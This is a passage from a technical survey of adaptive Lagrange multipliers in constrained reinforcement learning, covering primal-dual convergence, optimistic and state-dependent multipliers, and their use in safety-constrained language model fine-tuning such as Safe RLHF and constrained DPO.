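Lu and colleagues' analysis of the basic scheme requires nearly solving for the best policy at each λ. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, instead update the policy and λ together with the same constant step size. Their regularised method adds τ times the policy's entropy and τλ²/2 to the Lagrangian. In each round, it

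1. multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where Q is the expected future total of r − λc − τ ln π(a|s), and adjusts the results so that they add up to 1 and none falls below a small floor;
2. replaces λ with (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d), kept between 0 and a cap.

The factor 1 − ητ slowly pulls λ towards zero, which damps the oscillations but biases the result. When λ stops changing, the excess J_C − d equals τλ, so if λ is positive, the policy keeps violating the constraint. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, the method settles at λ = 1 and p = 0.5, which is 0.1 over the limit. With τ = 0.01, it settles at p = 0.41, which is 0.01 over.

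Ding and colleagues remove the violation by tightening the limit during training. In the example with τ = 0.1, training with a limit of 0.296 instead of 0.4 makes the policy settle at exactly p = 0.4. They prove that a suitable margin exists if the target error is small enough, but in practice the designer has to find it by measuring the cost.

To bring the return and the violation both within ε of the optimum, the method uses η proportional to ε⁴ and τ proportional to ε². It then needs about 1/ε⁶ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many rounds. The theorem assumes Slater's condition and exact values of Q and J_C. A version for policies that are log-linear in a set of features has the same rate but requires approximation errors as small as ε⁸.

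### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods stop the swings without changing the objective. In place of the current gradient g_k, they use

2g_k − g_{k−1} = g_k + (g_k − g_{k−1}),

which assumes that the latest change in the gradient will repeat itself.

Suppose the agent in the two-action example follows the gradient with η = 0.3, adding 0.3(1 − λ) to p and 0.3(p − 0.4) to λ in each step. The distance between (p, λ) and the solution (0.4, 1) grows by 4.4% per step until p reaches 0 or 1. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, prove that plain updates move away from the solution like this whenever the objective is a product of the two variables. If both updates use the optimistic gradient instead, the distance in the example eventually shrinks by about 5% per step.

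Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the update of λ optimistic, without changing the reinforcement learning algorithm, does not guarantee convergence. In their test, the policy and λ kept circling the solution. This is compatible with the success of proportional-integral control, which also changes only λ, because optimism in λ is the special case K_P = K_I. In the two-action example, this case is borderline because the proportional term almost exactly offsets the outward drift and adds no further damping. A larger K_P makes the policy and λ converge there.

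The optimistic method of Ding and colleagues takes a trial step with the previous gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it for a real step from the original point. The distance to the set of solutions shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, provided that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and every state has a positive probability of being the start. This factor depends on the problem and can be extremely close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and four actions, for instance, the theorem allows a step size of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

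The experiments used much larger steps, from 0.05 to 0.2, and the optimistic method still converged without visible oscillation. In a comparison at step size 0.1, the regularised method oscillated at first and then settled at a slightly lower return, while a standard primal-dual method ended with a policy that exceeded the limit. A PID controller also avoided oscillation, but its return was far from optimal. All methods used the same step size, so the PID result may partly reflect poor tuning.

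### Optimistic updates with neural networks

Moskovitz and colleagues' method, ReLOAD, applies the optimistic formula to both variables. They prove that it converges when it updates the occupancy measure, but they don't give a rate for that case. They have no theorem for the version with neural networks.

That version needs two precautions. The current and previous gradients usually come from different batches of experience, so their difference partly reflects which states the agent happened to visit. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous critic and evaluates both critics on the same batch. Reusing the old gradient instead worked almost as well in the two-state problem, because batches drawn from only two states are similar, but it did much worse on simulated robots. ReLOAD also limits how far each update can move the policy, and without this limit it failed to converge even in the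 two-state problem.

In one test, the agent moved a paddle to catch a falling ball but could spend only a limited time on the left side of the screen. With the ordinary method, the agent alternated between catching every ball but staying too long on the left, and ignoring the balls that fell there. With ReLOAD, it learned to wait on the right until the last moment. On the task with the height limit, the agent trained with ReLOAD learned to walk on its knees.

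The researchers also chose five control tasks with limits that make standard agents oscillate. ReLOAD had a higher final average score than the ordinary method, a PID controller and a fixed multiplier, over eight runs for each. The score was the reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so a high score doesn't prove that the final policy was feasible. The researchers found that an earlier benchmark used extreme limits, which avoided oscillation. When the limit is close to the lowest or highest possible cost, a single deterministic policy is often nearly optimal, and a designer may not need any of these remedies.

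### Faster rates and unknown environments

Ding and colleagues expected their theory to extend easily to several constraints. Müller and colleagues found this difficult because the argument that bounds the violation works only for one constraint. They solved the problem by letting the cap on λ grow as the target error shrinks. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues obtained much better rates.

| Method | Policy updates for error ε | Constraints | Further conditions |
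|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | One | Floor on action probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | One | Unique optimal visiting frequencies, every state a possible start |
| Müller and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε¹⁰ | Several | Episodes of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per multiplier update | 1/ε^3.5 | Several | Nearly optimal first policy |
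| Lu and colleagues, policy nearly solved at each λ | 1/ε² | Several | Inner training loop |

The rates omit some logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. All the rates assume Slater's condition, exact values and a policy stored as a table. Lu and colleagues extend their 1/ε^3.5 result to log-linear policies with approximation errors of at most about ε⁴. Their comparison lists a 2026 result by Mondal and Aggarwal for more general policies, which needs about 1/ε⁴ updates with a single constraint but relies on a condition that log-linear policies do not satisfy. Lu and colleagues tested their method on small problems, where it approached the optimum faster than five earlier last-iterate methods, and left large control tasks for future work.

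An agent learning in an unknown environment does not have exact values, so Müller and colleagues combine their method with optimistic estimates for rarely tried actions. They prove that the strong violation grows at most as K^0.93 over K episodes, which answered a question Yonathan Efroni and colleagues raised in 2020. The fraction of episodes that exceed the limit by any given amount therefore goes to zero, but perhaps very slowly, since halving the bound on this fraction takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes. The method did better than the bound in their simulations after they tuned its settings by hand.

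Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, had already proved a strong bound of about √K for a method based on the augmented Lagrangian, which the later paper describes as computationally inefficient. Without further assumptions, no method can avoid all violations in an unknown environment, because the agent may have to try an action to learn that it is unsafe.

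### Choosing between the remedies

| Deployed system | Storage | Bias | Guarantee for one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | All saved policies, or as few as two after measuring them | Shrinks with longer training and smaller steps | Expected cost near the limit before the draw, possibly far above it afterwards |
| Policy with λ as an input | One network and the current λ | Return lower by up to ηB²/2 with one constraint | None, but the average over a long run meets the limit |
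| Last policy, regularised | One network | Lower return from entropy, and some excess cost if λ leaks | Expected cost near the limit once training converges |
| Last policy, optimistic | One network, plus a second critic during training | None in the limit | Expected cost near the limit once training converges |

If the limit is a budget for one long run, such as energy or time away from a region, continuing to update the multiplier during deployment works well. If each episode involves a different person or vehicle, it is better to deploy a last policy that has converged, because then nobody receives a policy known to be over the limit. That policy is still guaranteed to meet the limit only on average, so single episodes can exceed it.

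## Multipliers that depend on the state, the task or the time

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state, so it can only enforce a limit on the average cost. Suppose the robot starts half its episodes in corridor A and half in corridor B, and chooses once per episode whether to go fast or slow. Going fast incurs a cost of 1 in either corridor but earns a reward of 1 in A and 3 in B, and the limit is 0.4. If the limit applies to the average, the best policy never goes fast in A and goes fast 80% of the time in B, so people in B face twice the intended risk. If the limit applies to each corridor separately, the best policy goes fast 40% of the time in both.

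No single λ produces that policy. When λ is between 1 and 3, the agent always goes slow in A and fast in B. At λ = 1, it is indifferent between the two speeds in A but still always goes fast in B. At λ = 3, it is indifferent in B but always goes slow in A. The policy requires a multiplier of 1 in corridor A and 3 in corridor B.

### One multiplier for each state

Let F(s) be the expected future cost from state s under the current policy. The constraint is now F(s) ≤ d for every state s in which an episode can start, and the Lagrangian becomes

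L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − E[λ(s)(F(s) − d)],

where the expectation is over starting states. Each λ(s) appears only in its own term. The derivation of the basic update therefore applies to each state separately, apart from a factor for how often the state occurs:

λ(s) ← max(0, λ(s) + η(F(s) − d)).

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so designers usually train a second neural network that takes the state as input and outputs λ(s).

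F can also measure the worst moment instead of a total. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a function h(s) that is positive in unsafe states, and defines V(s) as the largest value of h from s onwards. The constraint is V(s) ≤ 0. If s' is the next state, then V(s) = max(h(s), V(s')), so a critic can learn V much as it learns an ordinary value function.

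Complementary slackness now holds in each state, so the value of λ*(s) indicates whether that state is safe. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) apply this to highway driving in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*. λ*(s) is zero if the state is safe, positive and finite if it is on the boundary of the safe region, and infinite if no policy is safe from there. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 100 metres ahead, λ*(s) is 0 and the car can pursue its reward. If the obstacle is 25 metres ahead, the car must brake fully, and λ*(s) is large enough to outweigh the reward for keeping up speed. If it is 20 metres ahead, the car will crash whatever it does, so each update raises λ(s) further. In practice, Fischer and colleagues treat any value above a threshold as infinite.

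Yu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle extending beyond its permitted altitudes. Over five runs, it learned to stay within the permitted band and track the part of the circle inside it almost optimally. Methods with a single multiplier on total cost or a fixed penalty got higher returns, but with them the quadrotor kept leaving the band. Because the new method changed both the constraint and the multiplier, the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also caused more violations early in training, because it explores the edge of the safe region.

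### Why a multiplier network oscillates

The obvious way to train the network is to apply dual ascent to its weights w:

w ← w + α × the average of (F(s) − d)∇λ_w(s).

But a change in the weights affects λ in many states at once. Suppose λ_w(s) is a weighted sum of two features, which are (1, 0) in state A and (0.8, 0.6) in state B. If A is 0.5 over the limit and α = 0.1, the update raises λ(A) by 0.05, but it also raises λ(B) by 0.04, even if B is exactly at the limit. The effective step size also depends on the gradient of λ_w. The same excess changes λ nine times as much where the gradient has length 3 as where it has length 1.

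*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, describes two problems with multiplier networks. The network can penalise safe states because they resemble nearby hazards. Also, once the policy avoids a hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and updates for other states can erase the penalty that kept the agent away. Both problems add to the lag that already makes a single multiplier oscillate.

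### A quadratic term and a regression target

The paper's method, ALaM, changes the updates of both the policy and the multiplier. For the policy, it adds the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian in each state. With the limit at 0, the weight on cost in a state over the limit is then

λ(s) + ρF(s),

where ρ is the penalty coefficient. The second term responds to a violation immediately, although the multiplier network is updated only once every 200 policy steps. ρ grows by 1% whenever a measure of the overall violation exceeds 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

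For the multiplier, ALaM first computes the value that λ(s) should have after the update,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

and then trains the network to match these targets by minimising the mean squared error. If λ(s) = 1, ρ = 2 and F(s) = 0.3, the target is 1.6. For a neighbouring state with F(s) = 0, the target is its current λ.

Unless the maximum with 0 applies, the first gradient step on this error is the same as a step of plain dual ascent with a different step size, so it also moves the neighbour off its own target. From the second step on, training pulls the neighbour back. The benefit therefore depends on taking several steps towards a fixed target. ALaM takes five, but its pseudocode doesn't specify that the targets stay fixed during these steps. An engineer should compute the targets once before the five steps, because recomputing them each time would turn the procedure back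 into plain dual ascent.

The researchers combined ALaM with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses old data, and tested it on eight simulated robot tasks with five runs each. Averaged over the tasks, it had the best balance of return and cost among eight methods. SAC with a single multiplier and SAC with a plainly trained multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and a single-multiplier augmented Lagrangian reduced the oscillations but often lowered return. Oscillations also increased when the researchers kept ALaM's quadratic term but replaced the regression with plain dual ascent, so the regression target reduces oscillation beyond what the quadratic term does. The comparison is fairly well controlled because all these variants use SAC, but the paper reports the results only as curves, without numbers.

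The trained network also gave sensible values of λ. On a task with hazards, λ rose around the hazards as the robot's speed increased, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. Inside a hazard, λ fell with speed, because a faster robot leaves sooner. At high speeds, the network trained the plain way gave nearly the same high λ everywhere.

The convergence theorem provides weaker support. It assumes that the return is concave and F convex in the policy, which can fail, as in the example of the robot with two gates. It also relies on the unstated assumption that an optimal multiplier exists. In the earlier example with reward √a, cost a and a limit of 0, the stated assumptions hold but no optimal multiplier exists, so λ grows forever.

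### When one number is enough

A state-wise limit doesn't always require a separate multiplier for each state. If costs are never negative and the limit is 0, the average of F(s) can be 0 only if F(s) is 0 in practically every starting state, so the state-wise constraint is the same as a single constraint on the average. With a limit of 0 in the two corridors, any single λ above 3 makes the agent go slow in both.

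ALaM's constraint has this form in theory, so its advantage over one multiplier must come from easier training. A single λ has to be high enough to deter the agent from the most tempting hazard, and that high value magnifies small errors of the cost critic everywhere else. However, ALaM's experiments use a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0 to avoid overly cautious policies. With a positive tolerance, the two constraints differ, as in the corridors with a limit of 0.4.

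The tolerance also allows λ(s) to fall. With a limit of 0 and non-negative costs, F(s) − d is never negative, so plain updates can never lower λ(s). *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem. It learns a score for how likely the system is to stay safe after each action, and uses a multiplier that depends on both state and action to stop the score from declining. The objective counts any margin above this requirement, but only up to a very small ε. If ε were 0, the multiplier could never fall. On four simulated tasks, the method balanced reward and safety better than three baselines. The baselines also lacked the safety score, so the results don't show whether the multiplier needed to depend on state and action.

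### Rewards and costs that drift

The right multiplier can also change over time, as when weather alters how a car brakes. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let the rewards, costs, limits and transition probabilities differ from one episode to the next. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes have H steps, and in every episode some policy meets the limit with a margin of at least ξ, the earlier bound from a known safe policy becomes

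λ* ≤ H/ξ

throughout. The designer can again cap λ at twice this value and use the basic update.

The bound depends on the episode with the smallest margin. With H = 100, a margin of 10 gives a bound of 10, but a single episode with a margin of 0.1 raises it to 1,000. If some episode has no margin, there may be no finite bound, and a fixed cap could be too low. For this case, Ding and Lavaei remove the cap and regularise the multiplier, as in the method that makes the last policy converge.

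The resulting leak multiplies λ by 1 − ητ in each update. λ therefore cannot rise above the largest possible excess divided by τ, the level at which the leak cancels even the largest increase. This again allows some extra constraint violation, so τ has to be smaller for longer planned runs.

The algorithm also periodically resets the policy to choosing all actions equally often, so that it explores the changed environment, and discards old data when estimating returns and costs. The version without a margin requires a bound on how much the costs and transitions can change within each period. It uses this bound to make its cost estimates optimistic, so that a large λ doesn't amplify estimation errors.

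When states and actions are finite and the margin is known, the total shortfall in return and the total violation over M episodes both grow at most as M^(2/3) × B^(1/3), up to other factors. B measures the total change in the environment and in the best policy. If B stays fixed, halving the bound on the average violation takes about eight times as many episodes. If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to M and the bound on the average stops shrinking. Because the violation is a running total, cautious episodes cancel unsafe ones.

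### New tasks without retraining

The November 2026 paper *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adapts λ to tasks that the agent has never seen, while the network's weights stay fixed. The network already adapts to some extent by conditioning on its history of earlier episodes. The method, A-Lag, adds an output that predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action, and changes the action probabilities to

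π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−λĉ(a)).

If the network would otherwise choose fast and slow equally often, and their predicted costs are 1 and 0, then λ = 1 reduces the probability of going fast from 50% to 27%, and λ = 3 reduces it to 5%.

A-Lag starts each new task with λ = 0. After every episode, it adds

η × (episode cost − budget)/B_max

and keeps the result between 0 and λ_max. B_max is the largest budget used in that environment. The researchers set η equal to λ_max, so an episode that overspends by a fifth of B_max raises λ by a fifth of its range.

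To choose λ_max, they ran the agent on training tasks with fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and took the largest value before the final return fell to 75% of its level at λ = 0. This gave values between 1 and 30. The cap is set to protect the return and, unlike the caps in the convergence proofs, is not based on λ*, so it may be too low to enforce a tight budget.

For comparison, the researchers also selected a fixed λ for each environment from the same sweep, choosing the value with the lowest violation rate among those that didn't clearly reduce the return. The test environments were a grid with a hidden goal and obstacles (DarkRoom), two navigation tasks in which robots cannot sense hazards before touching them (PointGoal and CarGoal), and two running robots with a hidden speed limit (HalfCheetah and Ant). Each cell shows the result for the fixed multiplier, then the adaptive one.

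| Environment and fixed λ | Final return | Mean episode cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom, 0.3 | 0.831, 0.832 | 3.47, 3.45 | 19.0%, 18.0% |
| PointGoal, 1 | 0.150, 0.164 | 10.17, 9.69 | 13.7%, 13.7% |
| CarGoal, 0.3 | 0.484, 0.461 | 13.29, 11.80 | 18.7%, 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah, 0.3 | 220.8, 218.5 | 3.94, 3.59 | 18.0%, 15.8% |
| Ant, 10 | 274.4, 286.4 | 3.49, 4.08 | 17.4%, 18.4% |

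The adaptive rule had a lower mean cost in four of the five environments, but most differences are small and each number averages only three training runs. The adaptive λ also peaked above the fixed value in PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, so its lower cost there may come from a heavier penalty rather than from adapting λ. The researchers did not test a fixed λ equal to the adaptive rule's average, which would have separated the two explanations.

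A higher λ does not guarantee a lower cost. The paper proves that, for a given history, raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. But a different action leads to different states, and A-Lag predicts costs only one step ahead. In Ant, the adaptive multiplier lowered the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% at λ = 0 to 18.4%, but raised the average excess per episode from 1.56 to 2.23.

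### Limits that no policy can meet

If every policy exceeds the limit, λ keeps growing under the basic update. Suppose the floor in the two-action example is slippery for 1,000 rounds, so that even going slow has a cost of 0.5, which is 0.1 over the limit. With η = 0.3 and λ starting at 1, λ soon passes 2, and the agent starts going slow. λ then rises by 0.03 per round until it reaches about 32. When the floor dries and the cost of going slow returns to 0, λ has to fall below 1 before the agent goes fast. A cap or a leak shortens this delay.

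| Rule | Average cost on the slippery floor | Slow rounds after it dries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic update, no cap | 0.50 | 258 |
| Cap of 5 | 0.50 | 34 |
| Leak with τ = 0.1, no cap | 0.60 | About 6 |

The leak gives the fastest recovery but the highest cost, because it repeatedly lowers λ below 2, so the agent goes fast in a fifth of the rounds. The cap of 5 works well here because it is above the value at which the agent switches to going slow.

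When a constraint can't be met from some states, a state-dependent multiplier can confine the problem to those states. Suppose the cost limit is 0 and 1% of episodes start with the car 20 metres from the obstacle, too close to avoid a violation. The average cost can then never meet the limit, so a single λ keeps growing. In updates that divide by 1 + λ, the weight on reward shrinks towards zero for all episodes, and the agent stops learning its task. With λ(s), only the multipliers of the infeasible states have to grow, provided the network can keep them separate from those of neighbouring states. Yu and colleagues cap these multipliers at a large value, so in the infeasible states the agent almost ignores reward and minimises the worst violation, which is the sensible goal there.

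A designer who finds λ stuck at its cap can check whether the limit is achievable by training a policy to minimise cost alone. If that policy's cost is below the limit, the limit is achievable and the problem is the cap or the training. If the lowest cost found is 0.5 and the limit is 0.4, the limit is probably infeasible, although the search may have stopped at a local minimum. If the limit is infeasible, no update rule for λ can produce an acceptable policy, and the designer has to raise the limit or change the task, for instance by giving the car better brakes or starting it farther from the obstacle.

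## Adaptive multipliers in language model alignment

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In a constrained version, the model maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. A model can meet almost any such limit by refusing to answer, so the limit is rarely infeasible, but keeping the model helpful at the same time is difficult.

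The state is now a prompt x, and the policy π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving response y. If the whole response counts as one action, each episode has a single step. A separate neural network, the reward model, gives each response a helpfulness score r(x, y). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 is σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A response that scores 1 point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. A cost model c(x, y) scores harm in a similar way.

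Both scores are reliable only for responses like those that people have judged. The objective therefore penalises moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model from which training starts. The penalty is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two models agree. With a weight β > 0, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) − β KL(π, π_ref), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

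### The Safe RLHF update

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) was the first paper to combine RLHF with an adaptive multiplier, and later methods build on its approach. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For instance, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. The crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained the cost model on the rankings and the labels, so that a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means safe.

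Dai and colleagues limit the average cost of responses to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, because the ideal, a cost of at most 0 for every response, is hard to enforce. A limit of 0 on the average is not very strict, since the negative costs of safe responses can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. For example, three refusals with a cost of −5 each and one harmful answer with a cost of 10 average −1.25, which is within the limit.

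The multiplier changes on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d).

Here α is the step size, and the method estimates J_C with a moving average of the cost model's scores. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive without a reset at zero, but it also makes λ rise slowly when it is small, because a small step changes λ by about αλ²(J_C − d). With α = 0.04 and J_C − d fixed at 1, λ takes about 225 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, compared with 23 for the basic update with the same step size.

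For the policy, Dai and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, as OmniSafe does. They first assign half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so that its weight stays at β/2 after the division:

(J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) KL(π, π_ref).

Multiplying by 1 + λ shows that the KL penalty has weight β(1 + λ)/2 relative to the reward, which equals β at λ = 1 but 5β at λ = 9. As a side effect, a high multiplier also keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This should make training steadier, but unless λ ends at 1, the final policy is optimal for a different KL weight from the one the designer chose.

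### Adaptive λ against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, it did so for 2.45%. Based on human judges' comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B. But each round also used newly trained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of λ.

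A separate experiment compared the adaptive multiplier with training on r − νc, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 judged each resulting model against Alpaca-7B. Values of 0.5 and below improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and values of 5 and above did the opposite. Values of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the adaptive run still had better win rates. The paper reports these win rates only in a chart.

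The result shows that a coarse search over weights can miss a good trade-off. It is weaker evidence that λ needs to keep changing, because ν was never fixed at the value where the adaptive λ ended. The KL weight may also differ between the fixed and adaptive runs. If the fixed-weight runs used an ordinary KL penalty, the adaptive run had a penalty 1.5 times as strong whenever λ was 2.

### What the reference-model penalty changes

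The KL penalty removes the ties between policies at λ*. Over distributions of responses, reward and cost are linear and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so the Lagrangian is strictly concave and has one maximiser for each λ:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that in the two-action example the reference model goes fast 80% of the time and β = 0.1. The formula gives

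ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln 4 + (1 − λ)/0.1.

At λ = 1, reward and cost cancel and the policy stays at p = 0.8. It reaches the limit of p = 0.4 at λ* ≈ 1.18. If the reference model went fast half the time, the penalty would act like the entropy bonus discussed earlier, and λ* would be 1.04. The right multiplier now depends on the reference model as well as on reward, cost and limit.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the formula to find λ* before training. Substituting π_λ into the Lagrangian cancels everything except the normalising constant, which leaves

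g(λ) = λd + β × the average over prompts of ln E[exp((r − λc)/β)].

The expectation is over responses from the reference model, so a designer can estimate g without training a policy. The curvature of g is the variance of the cost among π_λ's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. As long as the curvature is positive, g has no kink and λ* is unique.

The procedure has four steps:

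1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference model, and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. For a trial λ, weight each stored response by exp((r − λc)/β), and rescale the weights to add up to 1 for each prompt. The weighted average cost estimates J_C(π_λ).
3. Apply the basic update to λ and repeat step 2 until λ settles.
4. Train the language model once, with the fixed reward r − λ*c.

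Only the last step trains the language model. The designer can reuse the stored scores for other limits or values of β, whereas an ordinary primal-dual method would need a new training run.

### How well the prediction holds

Huang and colleagues tested this on the same Alpaca model, with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. They set the limit relative to the reference model, requiring the safety score to improve by between −1.4 and 5.4 points. A relative limit avoids a weakness of preference data, which determine differences in cost between responses to the same prompt but not the absolute cost. The trained models' safety was close to the prediction, and they nearly met the constraints. According to GPT-4's judgements, the method was also safer than the methods it was compared with, including Safe RLHF, at any given level of helpfulness.

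The estimate of λ* stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict limits. This is probably because a small sample contains few very safe responses, so λ has to rise further before the weighted average meets the limit.

They prove that, with imperfect reward and cost models, the loss in the objective and the constraint violation are proportional to the models' errors. But they measure those errors on the reference model's responses, and training can make rare responses common. With β = 0.1, a response whose combined score r − λ*c is 1 higher than another's gains a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, in relative probability. A scoring error on a response the reference model almost never gives can therefore matter a great deal after training.

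Li and colleagues object that the formula for π_λ assumes the policy can take any distribution, while a real model is a neural network that may not reach π_λ. Policy networks for robots have the same problem. Huang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the problem was small for one 7-billion-parameter model with one constraint.

### Why training can still fail to settle

The KL penalty makes the Lagrangian strictly concave in the policy, but the Lagrangian is still linear in λ. Li and colleagues showed in February 2026 that ordinary primal-dual training can therefore keep oscillating even when the solution is unique. In their example, one action has reward 1 and cost 1, the other has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. The reference policy picks the first action 30% of the time, so it is already optimal. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates oscillated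 without converging, while an optimistic method converged.

A short calculation shows what the failure depends on. Suppose that the policy and λ change simultaneously, and that the policy moves in steps of its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With step size α for the policy and η for λ, each round near the solution multiplies the squared size of the swings by

1 − αβ + αηp(1 − p).

In the example this is about 1.05, so the swings grow. They would shrink if η were below β/(p(1 − p)), or about 0.24. They would also shrink, by about 1.5% per round, if λ were updated using the new policy instead of the old one. The KL penalty therefore damps the oscillation, but weakly when β is small.

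The optimistic method takes a trial step before each real one, like the method of Ding and colleagues described earlier. Li and colleagues prove that, for unrestricted distributions, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For neural networks, they prove that the method converges to a neighbourhood of the solution.

The size of that neighbourhood depends partly on the smallest probability the model assigns to any response. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^2,300 responses of 512 tokens, so this probability is practically zero. The theorem is therefore of little use for judging how close a real language model would get.

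In the test on Alpaca-7B, the researchers deliberately chose large step sizes, with a policy learning rate about five times that of Safe RLHF and a multiplier step size of 0.5 instead of 0.01 to 0.04. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended less safe. But the researchers applied the optimistic gradient only to ln λ and trained the policy with ordinary PPO. Moskovitz and colleagues had proved that optimism in λ alone does not guarantee convergence, so the experiment is stronger evidence for extra damping in λ than for the theorem.

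### Training with fewer models

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reduces the number of trained models to two. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

They first apply DPO to the helpfulness comparisons. The resulting model, π_r, is the best reply at λ = 0, and the best reply at any other λ is proportional to

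π_r(y|x) exp(−λc(x, y)/β).

The logarithm of π_r/π_λ is therefore λc/β plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. In the second stage, the researchers substitute this relation into the Bradley–Terry model for harm. The probability that people judge y_1 more harmful than y_2 becomes

σ((β/λ) × [ln(π_r(y_1|x)/π(y_1|x)) − ln(π_r(y_2|x)/π(y_2|x))]).

Fitting π to the harm comparisons with this formula trains the constrained model directly. Developers who already have a model trained for helpfulness can skip the first stage.

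The method does not require λ* in advance, but it retrains the second model for each new λ, so it saves memory more than computing time. The formula is also undefined at λ = 0, the correct multiplier when the limit doesn't bind. On a public set of safety comparisons and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Du and colleagues report a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than most earlier methods.

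### Constraints on database queries

Constraints in language model training can concern things other than harm. *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) trains models to turn questions into database queries. The reward is 1 if the query returns the correct result and 0 otherwise. There are also five constraints, each of which must hold at least 95% of the time. Among other things, the response must have the right format and be long enough, and the query must run. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which follows the basic update.

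Their Theorem 1 bounds the duality gap for a neural network:

0 ≤ D* − P* ≤ (β + B + BΛ)ν.

B bounds the reward and the amount by which each constraint can miss its threshold, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. ν measures how far the network is from matching any desired distribution of responses, and the network's KL divergence from the reference must also be within ν of that distribution's. If β = 0.01, B = 1, Λ = 2 and ν = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.03.

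The bound has no explicit factor for episode length because it treats a whole response as one action, but response length still affects the bound through ν. If the network's probabilities can be off by a total of 0.001 at each token, the error over a 300-token response can reach 0.3, which raises the bound in the example to about 0.9.

Chen and colleagues compared their models with SQL-R1, which uses hand-designed rewards. The table gives the percentage of queries with correct results. The SQL-R1 scores are those its developers reported.

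| Test | SQL-R1, 3B | ConstrainedSQL, 3B | SQL-R1, 7B | ConstrainedSQL, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, development set | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Spider, test set | 78.9 | 81.3 | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| BIRD, development set | 54.6 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 61.9 |

The constrained method did better in five of the six comparisons, though by less than a point in three of them. It also avoided hand-tuning weights for the separate requirements. The experiment doesn't show that adapting the multipliers helped, because no run used the same reward and constraints with fixed weights.

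### The case for a fixed hinge penalty

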